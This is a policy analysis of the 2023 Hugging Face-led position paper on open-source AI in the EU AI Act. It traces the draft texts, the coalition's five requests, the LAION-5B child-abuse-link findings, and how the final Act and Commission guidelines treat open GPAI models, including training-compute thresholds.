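# Hugging Face's 2023 Case for Open Machine Learning in the EU AI Act

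## The draft AI Act and open machine learning in mid-2023

In July 2023 Yacine Jernite published a short post on Hugging Face's policy blog, *AI Policy @🤗: Open ML Considerations in the EU AI Act*. Hugging Face hosts machine-learning models and datasets that anyone can download. The post introduces a 16-page position paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which the company wrote with the licensing nonprofit Creative Commons, the research groups EleutherAI and LAION, the code-hosting platform GitHub and the think tank Open Future.

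Open Future (2023) announced the paper on 26 July in a post with the same title. The post said the coalition wrote the paper because the European Parliament had just voted for rules on foundation models, which are broadly trained models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Those rules were part of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which was still a draft. The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, had published the first version on 21 April 2021. The Council, where the governments of the member states sit, adopted its own version on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted a third on 14 June 2023. The trilogue, the closed negotiation that turns the three versions into one law, opened on the day of Parliament's vote and met again on 18 July, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2023). The coalition wrote the paper for these negotiators.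 Open Future's post contains two paragraphs of argument and a list of five recommendations, which the paper explains in detail.

### The parts of an AI system

A machine-learning system is built around a model, which turns an input into an output. According to the position paper, developers make a model by choosing an architecture, which determines how the model's parameters fit together, and then training the model on data. Training sets the weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Deployment software manages the model's inputs and outputs, and the model and software together make up the AI system that a person uses.

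The source code of ordinary software is usually enough to explain and reproduce what a program does. A file of model weights is much less informative. To find out why a model behaves as it does, an engineer may also need the training data, the training code and the evaluation datasets, none of which is visible in the finished system. Open projects therefore emphasize documentation. A datasheet records why and how a dataset was collected, and a model card describes a model's design, intended uses, training data and test results.

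Different people often make different parts of an AI system. Training a large model is expensive, so developers commonly take a pre-trained model and fine-tune it, training it a little further for one task at a fraction of the original cost. Somebody else may then compress the result to run on cheaper hardware. By the paper's count, Hugging Face hosted over 250,000 models and 50,000 datasets in mid-2023, and GitHub hosted nearly 1.8 million machine-learning repositories. Of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub, nine belonged to individuals, nine to academic organisations and startups, and two to large technology companies. These figures show that many people without a compliance department were handling parts of AI systems, though popularity on GitHub is weak evidence of who pays for the largest training runs.

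### Degrees of openness

Developers can share models to varying degrees. At the closed end, a company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API). Customers send inputs and receive outputs, and the company can change the model or cut a customer off. The company has typically trained the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and it adds technical layers around the model.

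Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its licence may restrict what they do with it. For example, BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than 1,200 researchers, trained its multilingual model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and released it under a "Responsible AI License" that rules out certain uses. A developer may also publish a model's weights without disclosing anything about the training data.

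EleutherAI is near the open end of the spectrum. It has published every component needed to pre-train a large language model, including the training code and an 800-gigabyte dataset called the Pile. Its Pythia suite has 16 models, with 154 snapshots of each taken during training. All the models were trained on the same data in the same order, so researchers can study fairly precisely how training data affects a model's behavior.

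The position paper acknowledges that in 2023 there was no settled view of how much a developer must release before a model counts as open source. Its standard for meaningful transparency about training data covers where the data came from, what it contains and how the developers processed it.

The drafts also treated giving access to a model differently from handing it over. Recital 60f of Parliament's amendments, which the Official Journal printed the following year as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), covers foundation models that a company offers as a service. Such a company should keep cooperating with the businesses that build on its model for as long as the service runs, unless it transfers the trained model with extensive information on the datasets and the development process, or restricts the service so that its customers can comply without further help.

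### How the Act attaches duties

The Act works like EU product-safety law. Most duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A provider places a system on the market when it first makes the system available in the EU. The same duties apply when a provider puts a system into service, either by supplying it for first use or by using it itself.

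The draft Act's obligations are heaviest for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Before releasing such a system, its provider must run a quality management system, write technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements), affix the CE mark and register the system. The negotiators disagreed little about these requirements. A note that the Council's presidency sent to national delegations on 10 July 2023, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), marks most of them as provisionally agreed at technical level.

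The difficulty for open development is determining what triggers the Act's duties. Open Future explains that, in the Act's terminology, a product is "made available on the market" when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Suppose a volunteer group trains a language model and uploads it to a public repository, and a company later uses it to build a tool for sorting job applications. The group has no customers and may never learn that the company exists. If the upload counts as placing the model on the market, the group is a provider and has duties from that day; otherwise, the duties begin with the company. The outcome for the group was different under each of the three texts.

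### The Commission's proposal and the Council's position

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by use. It banned certain practices, set requirements for high-risk systems and added transparency duties for some others, including systems that interact with people or generate images, audio or video. The position paper describes the proposal as governing "only high risk AI systems", which leaves out the bans and the transparency duties. The proposal applied to a model only once somebody built it into a system with a regulated use. The company with the job-application tool would therefore have been a provider of a high-risk system, and the volunteer group would have had no obligations.

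Classifying AI systems by use works badly for a model with no particular use, so the Council proposed a new category, the "general purpose AI system". Its May 2022 draft (Council of the EU, 2022) already defined the category regardless of how a provider releases the system, including as open source. The Council wanted to share responsibility fairly along the value chain, the line of developers from the first model to the final product. Because a general-purpose system may become part of a high-risk one, the Council reasoned that the general-purpose system's provider should meet proportionate requirements and help the final provider comply.

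The position the Council adopted in December kept open-source software within the definition, in Article 3(1b). As the position paper quotes it, Article 4a(2) applied the rules even to a pre-trained model that the user still had to fine-tune. It was less clear what the rules would require. The coalition read the text as applying many of the high-risk requirements to open-source projects, while Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* reported that the Council had left the obligations to implementing acts, secondary rules that the Commission would write later. Both descriptions can be right if the high-risk requirements were the starting point and the Commission was to adapt them. In that case, the volunteer group would have had duties but could not yet have known which ones.

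Article 2(6) and (7) of the Council's draft exempted AI systems for scientific research and development from the Act, as well as research and development activity in general. The draft would also have let companies test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox, a controlled scheme in which an authority supervises trials of new systems.

### Parliament's text

The European Parliament adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amendments contained the most explicit protection for open-source developers in any of the three texts, but excluded foundation models from it.

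The protection begins in three recitals. In EU law the articles bind, while recitals state the reasons for them and guide how courts read them. Recital 12a would keep free and open-source AI components, models included, outside the Act. The exception is a component that a provider places on the market or puts into service as part of a high-risk system, a system under the Act's bans, or one with transparency duties. Recital 12b addresses the trigger directly: neither developing such components collaboratively nor posting them on open repositories should count as placing on the market. It then lists signs of commercial activity that might change the answer:

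- charging a price for the component, except between micro-enterprises;
- charging for technical support;
- running a software platform through which the provider earns money from other services;
- using personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

The platform clause is relevant to companies that host models for free and sell services around them. Recital 12c frees developers of open-source components from duties towards the companies that build on their work, but encourages these developers to publish model cards and data cards.

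Article 2(5e) turns Recital 12a into a binding rule, with the same exceptions for high-risk, banned and transparency-bound systems. It then adds a sentence that appears in none of the three recitals, "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models". This is hard to reconcile with Recital 12b, under which a volunteer group that uploads its model has placed nothing on the market. The same group seems to owe the full set of foundation-model duties under Articles 2(5e) and 28b, since Article 28b expressly covers models under free and open-source licences. Where a recital and an article conflict, the article would normally prevail. The European Parliament's later summary of its position, *Artificial intelligence act*, states that the development of open-source components "would be largely exempted", which is true of most components but not of foundation models, which had become the most important.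 The final Act also has an open-source exemption, in Article 2(12), but Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, finds it very limited in scope.

Article 3(1c) defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Recital 60g excluded narrower pre-trained models that developers cannot adapt as widely. The definition set no threshold for size, computing power or number of users. Parliament defined "large training runs" as those above "a very high threshold" of computing resources, but Article 28b did not use the term. The coalition estimated that several hundred openly available models already met the definition of a foundation model.

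Article 28b required every provider of a foundation model to do the following before making it available on the market or putting it into service. The numbers and letters are from Parliament's text.

- **2(a)** Identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, reduce them, and document those that remain.
- **2(b)** Use only datasets under proper data governance, which includes checking whether the sources are suitable and whether the data are biased.
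- **2(c)** Design the model for adequate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity throughout its life, and test it extensively.
- **2(d)** Apply standards for saving energy and resources, and build the model so that its consumption can be measured and logged. This duty would wait until the standards existed.
- **2(e)** Write extensive technical documentation and clear instructions, so that companies building on the model can meet their own duties.
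- **2(f)** Set up a quality management system to ensure and document compliance, with some freedom to experiment in how.
- **2(g)** Register the model in an EU database.

Paragraph 3 added that the provider must keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after release. Paragraph 4 dealt with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. It bound providers of the foundation models inside such systems, and also anyone who specialises a foundation model into one, so that a developer who only fine-tunes could come under it:

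- **4(a)** Meet the Act's transparency duty, so that people know they are dealing with an AI system.
- **4(b)** Train the model with adequate safeguards against producing illegal content, while respecting freedom of expression.
- **4(c)** Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

Recital 60g states that Parliament did not regard these duties as equivalent to the high-risk regime. Recital 60h acknowledges that third-party auditing methods for foundation models were still under development, and it relies on developers' internal assessments, with independent evaluators as one possible aid. This affects how to read 2(a), which the position paper takes to involve "independent auditors", raising concerns about the cost of hiring them. Parliament's text refers to "independent experts" and gives their involvement as an example of an appropriate method.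 A provider could have argued that other methods would do, though a small project might not have wanted to test that argument with a regulator.

Article 2(5d) exempted research, testing and development on an AI system before its release, provided that the work respected fundamental rights and EU law. The exemption did not cover testing in real-world conditions. Parliament still allowed such tests, subject to any duties in the rest of the Act, and it empowered the Commission to adopt further rules against abuse of the exemption. Open developers were uncertain whether the exemption covered public demonstrations, the web pages where anyone can try a new model. The coalition feared that these would count as real-world testing.

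Real-world testing was one of the few points here on which negotiators were already making progress. In a note of 10 July, the presidency of the Council of the EU asked governments whether they could accept such tests for high-risk systems if national authorities had more control and the conditions on personal data were stricter. It put the matter on the agenda for 18 July. Foundation models were still among twelve topics without a political agreement when the Council prepared for the fifth trilogue, in December.

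## July 2023: the arguments and five requests of Hugging Face and its partners

Jernite's post offers little evidence. He writes that Hugging Face has seen firsthand how open development helps its community share new techniques easily, combine components to suit their needs, and see into every part of what they build. He adds that transparency makes the technology more accountable and inclusive, and concludes that the Act needs open development to reach its goals. He then lists the five requests. The figures and case studies are all in the position paper, which makes two main arguments, one about safety and one about competition.

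### Open access and outside scrutiny

The coalition argued that openness would make AI safer, because it is hard to tell from a finished system alone why it behaves as it does. Unless the developer publishes the training data and code, everyone else has to accept the developer's account of a fault. Publishing them lets academics, regulators and other developers investigate for themselves. The coalition expected this wider group to find more faults, trace them to their causes and check whether a repair had worked.

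EleutherAI and its co-signatories drew most of their evidence from their own projects. BigScience, which Hugging Face supported, divided its researchers into more than 30 working groups. Each group studied a different question about BLOOM and had direct access to the other groups' components. The project also released a search engine for BLOOM's training data, which lets users check whether the data contains a test's questions or private information. Outside researchers later adapted BLOOM to new languages and built it into a chatbot.

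EleutherAI's Pythia is stronger evidence because it allows research that a closed model rules out. Researchers can look up when a model was trained on a given passage, then use the suite's 2,464 snapshots to test whether the model reproduces that passage later in training. This work is relevant to copyright and privacy. Researchers can also compare bias in the data with bias in the output. This requires both the data and the weights, and a company that sells API access usually provides neither.

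The paper's most concrete case is Lensa, an app that turns selfies into stylised portraits. Lensa runs on Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model that Stability AI developed and trained on LAION's LAION-5B dataset. According to the paper, a reporter used open access to the dataset to identify specific images that make the app more likely to sexualise women.

The reporter, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review, generated 100 avatars of herself in December 2022. Sixteen were topless, and another 14 showed her in skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. A white colleague got significantly fewer images of this kind. Her finding about the dataset was more modest than the coalition's description of it. She had reported in September that searching the data for keywords such as "Asian" returned almost nothing but pornography. This could plausibly explain her avatars, but her article does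 not link any particular training image to the app's output.

Her search also relied on open data, not open weights, so the Lensa case is mainly an argument for publishing training data. Anyone could have searched LAION's dataset even if Stability AI had kept the model on its own servers. If Stability AI had instead released the weights and kept the data secret, outsiders could have measured the bias but would have had to guess at its cause. Measuring bias is still useful. In a follow-up, MIT Technology Review (2022) described a tool by Sasha Luccioni, a Hugging Face researcher, that lets anyone explore the model's stereotypes, such as depicting white men as doctors and women as maids.

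The paper's discussion of Lensa omits the role of open weights, which let a company run a model itself and leave out its safety filter. A Stability AI spokesperson told Heikkilä that Stability had released the original model with such a filter, which Lensa did not appear to have used.

### Shared components and smaller competitors

The competition argument concerns the cost of training. Organisations that could not afford to train a large model alone can pool their resources, as BigScience did, or rely on research grants of computing power, as EleutherAI did. Others can then adapt the model cheaply, for example by low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. A small company can choose the model that suits its product and keep full control of it, whereas an API customer has to take what the seller offers.

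Open development served people whom the largest companies had neglected, and the position paper's best evidence for this is about languages. Most commercial models were built mainly for English, while European research institutions released models in Spanish, Basque, French and the Nordic languages. Other developers fine-tuned EleutherAI's models for Spanish and German, and trained Romanian and Slovak models from scratch.

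It is less clear that open developers could challenge those companies in their main markets. The coalition stated that open collaborations can produce large models "competitive with those of private entities", but included no benchmark results to support this. It also cited an estimate that open-source software adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's GDP, but that figure is for ordinary software after decades of development. The cheap part of the process also depends on someone donating computing power or giving away a model that cost a great deal to train.

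### The five requests

The coalition wrote its requests as changes to Parliament's text, which was the most recent and had the most detailed rules on components. It modeled them on two other EU laws then under negotiation, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive. Drafts of those laws exempted open-source software supplied outside a commercial transaction. They also exempted its development, even by a company's employees, and placed the duties on the manufacturer that builds the software into a product.

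The post and the paper list the same five requests. The reasons are from the paper.

1. Define AI components clearly. Parliament had exempted open-source "components" without a definition, so developers could not be sure what the exemption covered. The coalition did not suggest a definition of its own.
2. Clarify that developing open-source components collaboratively and posting them in public repositories does not bring developers under the Act. Parliament's recitals protected this work, but Article 2(5e) excluded foundation models. In GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, the company warned that the Act might otherwise regulate upstream projects like commercial products.
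3. Support the AI Office, a new EU body that Parliament had proposed, and involve open-source developers in its work. The coalition wanted a regulator with enough capacity to coordinate national authorities and to clarify the rules as open development changed.
4. Permit limited testing in real-world conditions under the research exemption. Public demos let people without technical resources probe a model and report its weaknesses. The coalition recognised that Parliament had excluded such testing to avoid a loophole, but it did not say what "limited" should mean. A demo that anyone can use indefinitely is hard to tell apart from a finished service.
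5. Set proportional requirements for foundation models, with different treatment for different uses and ways of developing them. This was a request to rewrite Article 28b.

Hugging Face and GitHub stood to gain from the second request. Both companies host public repositories, and developers may decide not to upload a model if doing so could bring legal duties. The fourth request would also have helped Hugging Face, which hosted 50,000 demos. GitHub had taken part in the debate on the Act since 2021, and its chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, had spoken to policymakers in Brussels about the need to exempt developers. EleutherAI and LAION had no comparable business to protect, but they released foundation models and would have had to comply with Article 28b. The paper discloses that its signatories include commercial organisations but does not discuss what each would gain. These interests do not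 make the requests wrong, because a volunteer group faces the same difficulty whoever hosts its files, but they are a reason to look for evidence from outside the coalition.

Hosting open models has since proved valuable. On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) wrote that the platform hosted more than 3 million models, about twelve times the 2023 figure, and promised that it would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department is looking into whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies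 had not completed the sale by 4 December and were aiming for the first half of 2027. Nvidia also appears to regard regulation of open models as a business risk. An automated summary of its stock-market filing, secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), lists a new risk factor on government restrictions that could affect the platform.

### Objections to the foundation-model duties

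The coalition accepted that some of Article 28b was justified, but objected that Parliament had written the rest for a company that controls the whole development process. It singled out four duties that volunteer projects would struggle to meet.

The paper called the quality management system in 2(f) the biggest obstacle. Such a system typically depends on a final product, whose purpose determines what counts as good enough, and on staff who know both the law and the technology. A volunteer project usually has neither. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act*, also said quality management could be expensive for research labs and small companies, but described documentation of models and datasets as "much needed". He worked for Hugging Face, so this is not independent support. Parliament's text left providers some freedom to experiment with their systems, which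 weakens the objection about a final product but not the one about staff.

Second, the coalition objected that 2(a) might require outside auditors, whom it considered costly and, for many models, unnecessary. It added that independent experts can already examine an open model more easily than a closed one. That is true, but access does not guarantee that anyone qualified will examine the model, or will do so before it is widely used.

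The coalition pointed out that open projects often train on other people's computers. Only the owner of a computing cluster can accurately measure how much energy a training run uses, so these projects could not meet 2(d) alone. It seems the law could fix this by requiring the owner to share the measurements. Elsewhere in the paper, the coalition listed better tracking of training costs as a benefit of open development.

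The last difficulty was the requirement in paragraph 3 to keep documentation for ten years. EleutherAI was a volunteer group without legal status for nearly three years, and such groups can dissolve at any time. A public repository could store the files, but national authorities would still need someone to request them from. The coalition identified a real gap, because Parliament had assumed in its draft that every model has a lasting organisation behind it.

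All four objections relied on the coalition's view of open models like Pythia and BLOOM as research artifacts, meant for use in products only after further adaptation. The coalition contrasted them with commercial APIs that may serve millions of people. This description fits Pythia well but Stable Diffusion poorly, because a company released Stable Diffusion and another company soon built it into a very popular app.

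### The two-tier proposal

The coalition proposed splitting Article 28b into two tiers. The baseline would apply to every foundation model that a provider puts into service or makes available on the market. It would consist of paragraphs 2(a) on risk, 2(b) on data governance, 2(e) on documentation, and 4 on generative AI. The remaining duties would apply only to models that are commercially deployed or reach a certain threshold. The AI Office would set that threshold based on current research and periodically review both the threshold and the duties.

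Matching duties to a model's reach is sensible, and it would have removed most of the burdens that volunteers could not meet. But the coalition did not propose a way to measure the threshold, whether by computing power, capability or number of users. Muñoz Ferrandis argued a week later that regulators should not use a model's "power" as the main metric and should find something more tangible, but he did not name an alternative.

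The baseline also keeps 2(a), the duty the coalition had just criticised for possibly requiring audits. The two positions are compatible if the coalition wanted the risk assessment without compulsory auditors. But it proposed no new wording for 2(a), so a volunteer group in the lower tier still wouldn't have known whether it needed an audit.

A more serious omission concerns 2(c), the duty to design and extensively test a model for safety, cybersecurity and other qualities. The coalition made no specific objection to this duty, yet the proposal would apply it only to models in the upper tier. A free model below the threshold would therefore need a risk assessment but not the testing in 2(c). An honest risk assessment probably requires some testing, and the coalition could have said how much it expected.

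The baseline also might not have applied to volunteers at all. It covers only models that a provider has placed on the market or put into service, and under the second request, posting a model in a public repository would not count as either. Under the two requests together, a volunteer group that only uploaded its model would have no duties, however capable the model. The coalition may not have intended this, since it also wrote that requirements for all foundation models should focus on risk, transparency and documentation.

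### Misuse and the case of LAION-5B

The position paper states that AI needs standards, oversight and clear liability for harm as well as openness. However, its discussion of risk is mostly about accidental faults such as bias, which outsiders can find and developers can correct. It says little about deliberate misuse and does not mention that developers cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Creative Commons was more direct in its own announcement of the paper, acknowledging that open-source AI can make harmful uses accessible to more people. It opposed a full exemption partly for that reason, but none of the five requests deals specifically with misuse.

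Five months later, the dataset behind the paper's Lensa example became a test of the argument. LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, with captions. It contains no images (LAION, 2023), so anyone who trains a model on it must first download them. On 20 December, Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the links led to many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse, and to further images that outside organisations then verified. Data Phoenix puts the report's total at 1,008 links to confirmed or likely abuse material, or roughly one in every 5.8 million entries.

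David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, had begun the work in about September 2023, after an outside party raised concerns about the dataset. He started with the entries that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be explicit, and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. Thiel then used the dataset's mathematical representations of images to find similar ones, and sent those through PhotoDNA too. His team never had to view the images. About 30 percent of the links they checked were dead, and Thiel guessed that the true total was two to five times what he had found.

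He described all this in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, and said the study was possible only because the developers had been open about their training material. He suspected that other image models had the same problem to varying degrees, but nobody outside the companies could check. This evidence from a critic of the dataset shows that the coalition was right on this point.

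Openness had also spread the material and made it difficult to remove. LAION took the dataset offline, but research groups already had copies. Thiel explained that even a corrected version was dangerous to publish in the usual way, because the public record of changes would show which links the editors had deleted, and people could use those links to find abuse images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets are hard to clean or stop distributing when no central authority hosts the data.

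LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the report. It worked on this version with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian centre and the Stanford team, and offered it in two editions, "research" and "research-safe" (LAION, 2024). The partners removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*.

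The new dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old one. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of which developers had trained further to produce explicit images. He told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models, and that he knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used such models to make explicit images of schoolchildren. The abuse images were probably only part of the cause, because the early models had also learned from pictures of children and from adult pornography, and they were good at combining concepts.

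LAION had filtered the data with keywords and a classifier, but Thiel said it could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. The duty in 2(b) to use properly governed data, which the coalition kept in the baseline, would have been the natural place to require such a check. But 2(b) applied to providers of foundation models, so it would have covered Stability AI's training of Stable Diffusion, while LAION, as the publisher of an open dataset, would have had no duty to check the links before releasing them.

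## 2024 to 2026: what the law adopted and how it treats open models

The AI Act became law in June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. It regulates general-purpose AI models (GPAI models) instead of Parliament's "foundation models". GPAI models display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The coalition did best on its request for proportional duties and worst on real-world testing.

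| Request in July 2023 | Provision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define AI components | Recital 103 | A description, but no definition in the articles |
| Keep collaborative development and public repositories outside the Act | Article 2(12), Recital 103 | Granted for some open-source systems, but not for GPAI models |
| Support the AI Office and involve open-source developers | Articles 64 and 67 | The office and an advisory forum exist, with no reserved place for open-source developers |
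| Permit limited real-world testing under the research exemption | Article 2(8) | Refused |
| Set proportional requirements for foundation models | Articles 51 and 53 to 55 | Granted, with lighter duties than the coalition had proposed |

### Open-source components and systems

Recital 103 describes open-source components as the software and data of an AI system, including models, tools, services and processes. This covers almost anything a developer might publish, but the binding articles use the word "components" without defining it.

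One place this matters is Article 25(4), which requires a company that builds a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with each supplier of a model or component, setting out the information and technical access the company needs. Suppliers who publish under an open-source licence are exempt, unless they are supplying a GPAI model. Suppose again that a company uses a volunteer group's language model to build a tool for sorting job applications. If the model is a GPAI model, Article 25(4), read literally, requires the group to sign an agreement with a company it may never have heard of. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, kept this wording and made breaches subject to fines. The rule will apply to job-application tools from 2 December 2027.

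According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the amended text, the general exemption in Article 2(12) excludes AI systems under free and open-source licences from the Act, with the same three exceptions as Parliament's draft: high-risk systems, banned systems and those with transparency duties under Article 50. Article 50 covers chatbots and systems that generate text, images, audio or video, so much of the AI that people now download and use falls outside the exemption, though an open-source spam filter would still qualify.

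### Uploading a model to a public repository

Parliament's Recital 12b would have established that posting a component on an open repository does not count as placing it on the market. Recital 103 of the final Act establishes only that posting one there does not, in itself, count as monetizing it.

The European Commission took the opposite view from Parliament on GPAI models. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer places a GPAI model on the market by uploading it for the first time to a public catalogue, hub or repository. The provider is whoever developed and uploaded the model, not the company that hosts the files. For a collaborative project, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the project itself.

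Hugging Face and GitHub therefore obtained the protection they needed as hosts, but developers of GPAI models did not. The developers' duties start on the day they upload a model, which the coalition had tried to prevent. A volunteer group could argue that the duties do not apply to it because it did not supply its model in the course of a commercial activity. However, commercial activity can include free releases, and the Commission accepts that the examples in its guidelines need case-by-case assessment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and few volunteer groups could afford to test their defence in court.

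The Commission was more lenient with people who adapt someone else's model. They become providers only if the change is significant. As a guideline, a change is significant if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Low-rank adaptation and ordinary fine-tuning take far less. Those who do become providers have duties only for the modification.

### The AI Office and public demos

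The AI Office now exists within the Commission, which is solely responsible for enforcing the rules on GPAI models. The 2026 amendments gave the office more powers over systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, and require that the office receive adequate resources. The coalition also wanted a role for open-source developers, but this is less evident in the law. Article 67 calls for an advisory forum that balances industry, start-ups, small companies, civil society and academia, but does not mention open-source developers. Like anyone else, they could respond to the public consultation on the guidelines in April and May 2025.

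The Act's research exemptions do not help developers who want to test models in public. Article 2(6), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The coalition had feared that regulators would treat public demos as real-world testing. Under the guidelines, developers can be worse off than that. Making a chatbot available through a web interface counts as placing its GPAI model on the market, so a developer who opens a demo of a new GPAI model may already be a provider. The 2026 amendments let companies test more kinds of high-risk systems in real-world conditions and give member states until 2 August 2027 to have a regulatory sandbox running. Both changes could help, for example, a manufacturer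 with an AI component for a medical device, but they do little for researchers who want the public to try a language model.

### What providers must do

Under Article 53, the provider of a GPAI model must:

- write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- inform companies that build the model into their own systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rightsholders who have opted out of having their work mined for data;
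- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Article 54 also requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of open-source models from the first two duties in Article 53(1) and from appointing a representative. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about that data (Recital 104).

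The exemption does not apply to a model that poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Article 55 also requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Commission can change the threshold as technology advances. The coalition had not proposed a measure for its own threshold, and legislators chose a measure close to the "power" metric that Muñoz Ferrandis had opposed.

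Below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act requires less of open-source models than the coalition's baseline of risk assessment, data governance and documentation. Providers of GPAI models at this level, open or closed, do not have to assess their models' risks. Open-source providers are also exempt from the formal documentation duties. To qualify, they must publish information about the model's architecture and use, which under the guidelines includes its capabilities and limitations and the technical means for building it into a system. A good model card would contain most of this information, but a developer could write one without doing much safety testing.

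The Act is stricter on copyright than the coalition's baseline, because the summary must describe the training content as a whole and the provider must also have a copyright policy. Outsiders could learn from such a summary which datasets to look for, but they could not use it to search the data itself, which Thiel was able to do with LAION-5B.

### The licence and monetisation tests

A model counts as open source only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a separate licence for certain commercial uses or above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 appears to fail this test, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a separate licence.

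The Commission's guidelines are less clear about restrictions for safety reasons. One paragraph allows no limits on use beyond requiring attribution and sharing on comparable terms. A later one lets developers exclude uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. The later paragraph seems to be an exception, but the Commission does not explain how broad it is.

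The provider must also not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. Recital 103 appears to disqualify a component if its developer earns money from related technical support or services, but the Commission reads this narrowly. A company may sell optional support, or even a premium version with advanced features, alongside the free model. It loses the exemption if users have to buy support to get access, if commercial users have to pay, or if the model is available only on a site that charges or shows advertisements. It also loses the exemption if it collects personal data in return for access, unless the data is used only for the model's security.

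Hugging Face responded in August 2025 with a guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, and an interactive app that helps developers work out which articles apply to them. The guide acknowledges that this can be difficult, although the coalition Hugging Face belonged to had asked for clear rules in 2023.

### Four models measured against the thresholds

The definition of a GPAI model does not include a numerical threshold, so the Commission set one in the guidelines. A model is likely to qualify if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission's consultation had used a lower threshold, but the Commission raised it after deciding that some of its smaller example models, which non-commercial groups had trained purely for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover.

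For a large language model that uses all its parameters at every step (a dense model), the guidelines give a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to calculate an output and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Some newer models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each token, so the usual practice is to count only the active parameters. The parameter and token figures below come from the developers' own papers.

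| Model | Parameters counted | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B (2023) | 12 billion | 300 billion | 2.2 × 10^22 | None |
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10^23 (GPAI model) |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion active | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 10^23 (GPAI model) |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 (systemic risk) |

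EleutherAI's Pythia-12B was trained with about a fifth of the guideline's threshold compute, so it is probably not a GPAI model, in which case EleutherAI has no duties for it under these rules. The coalition wanted this result for research artifacts.

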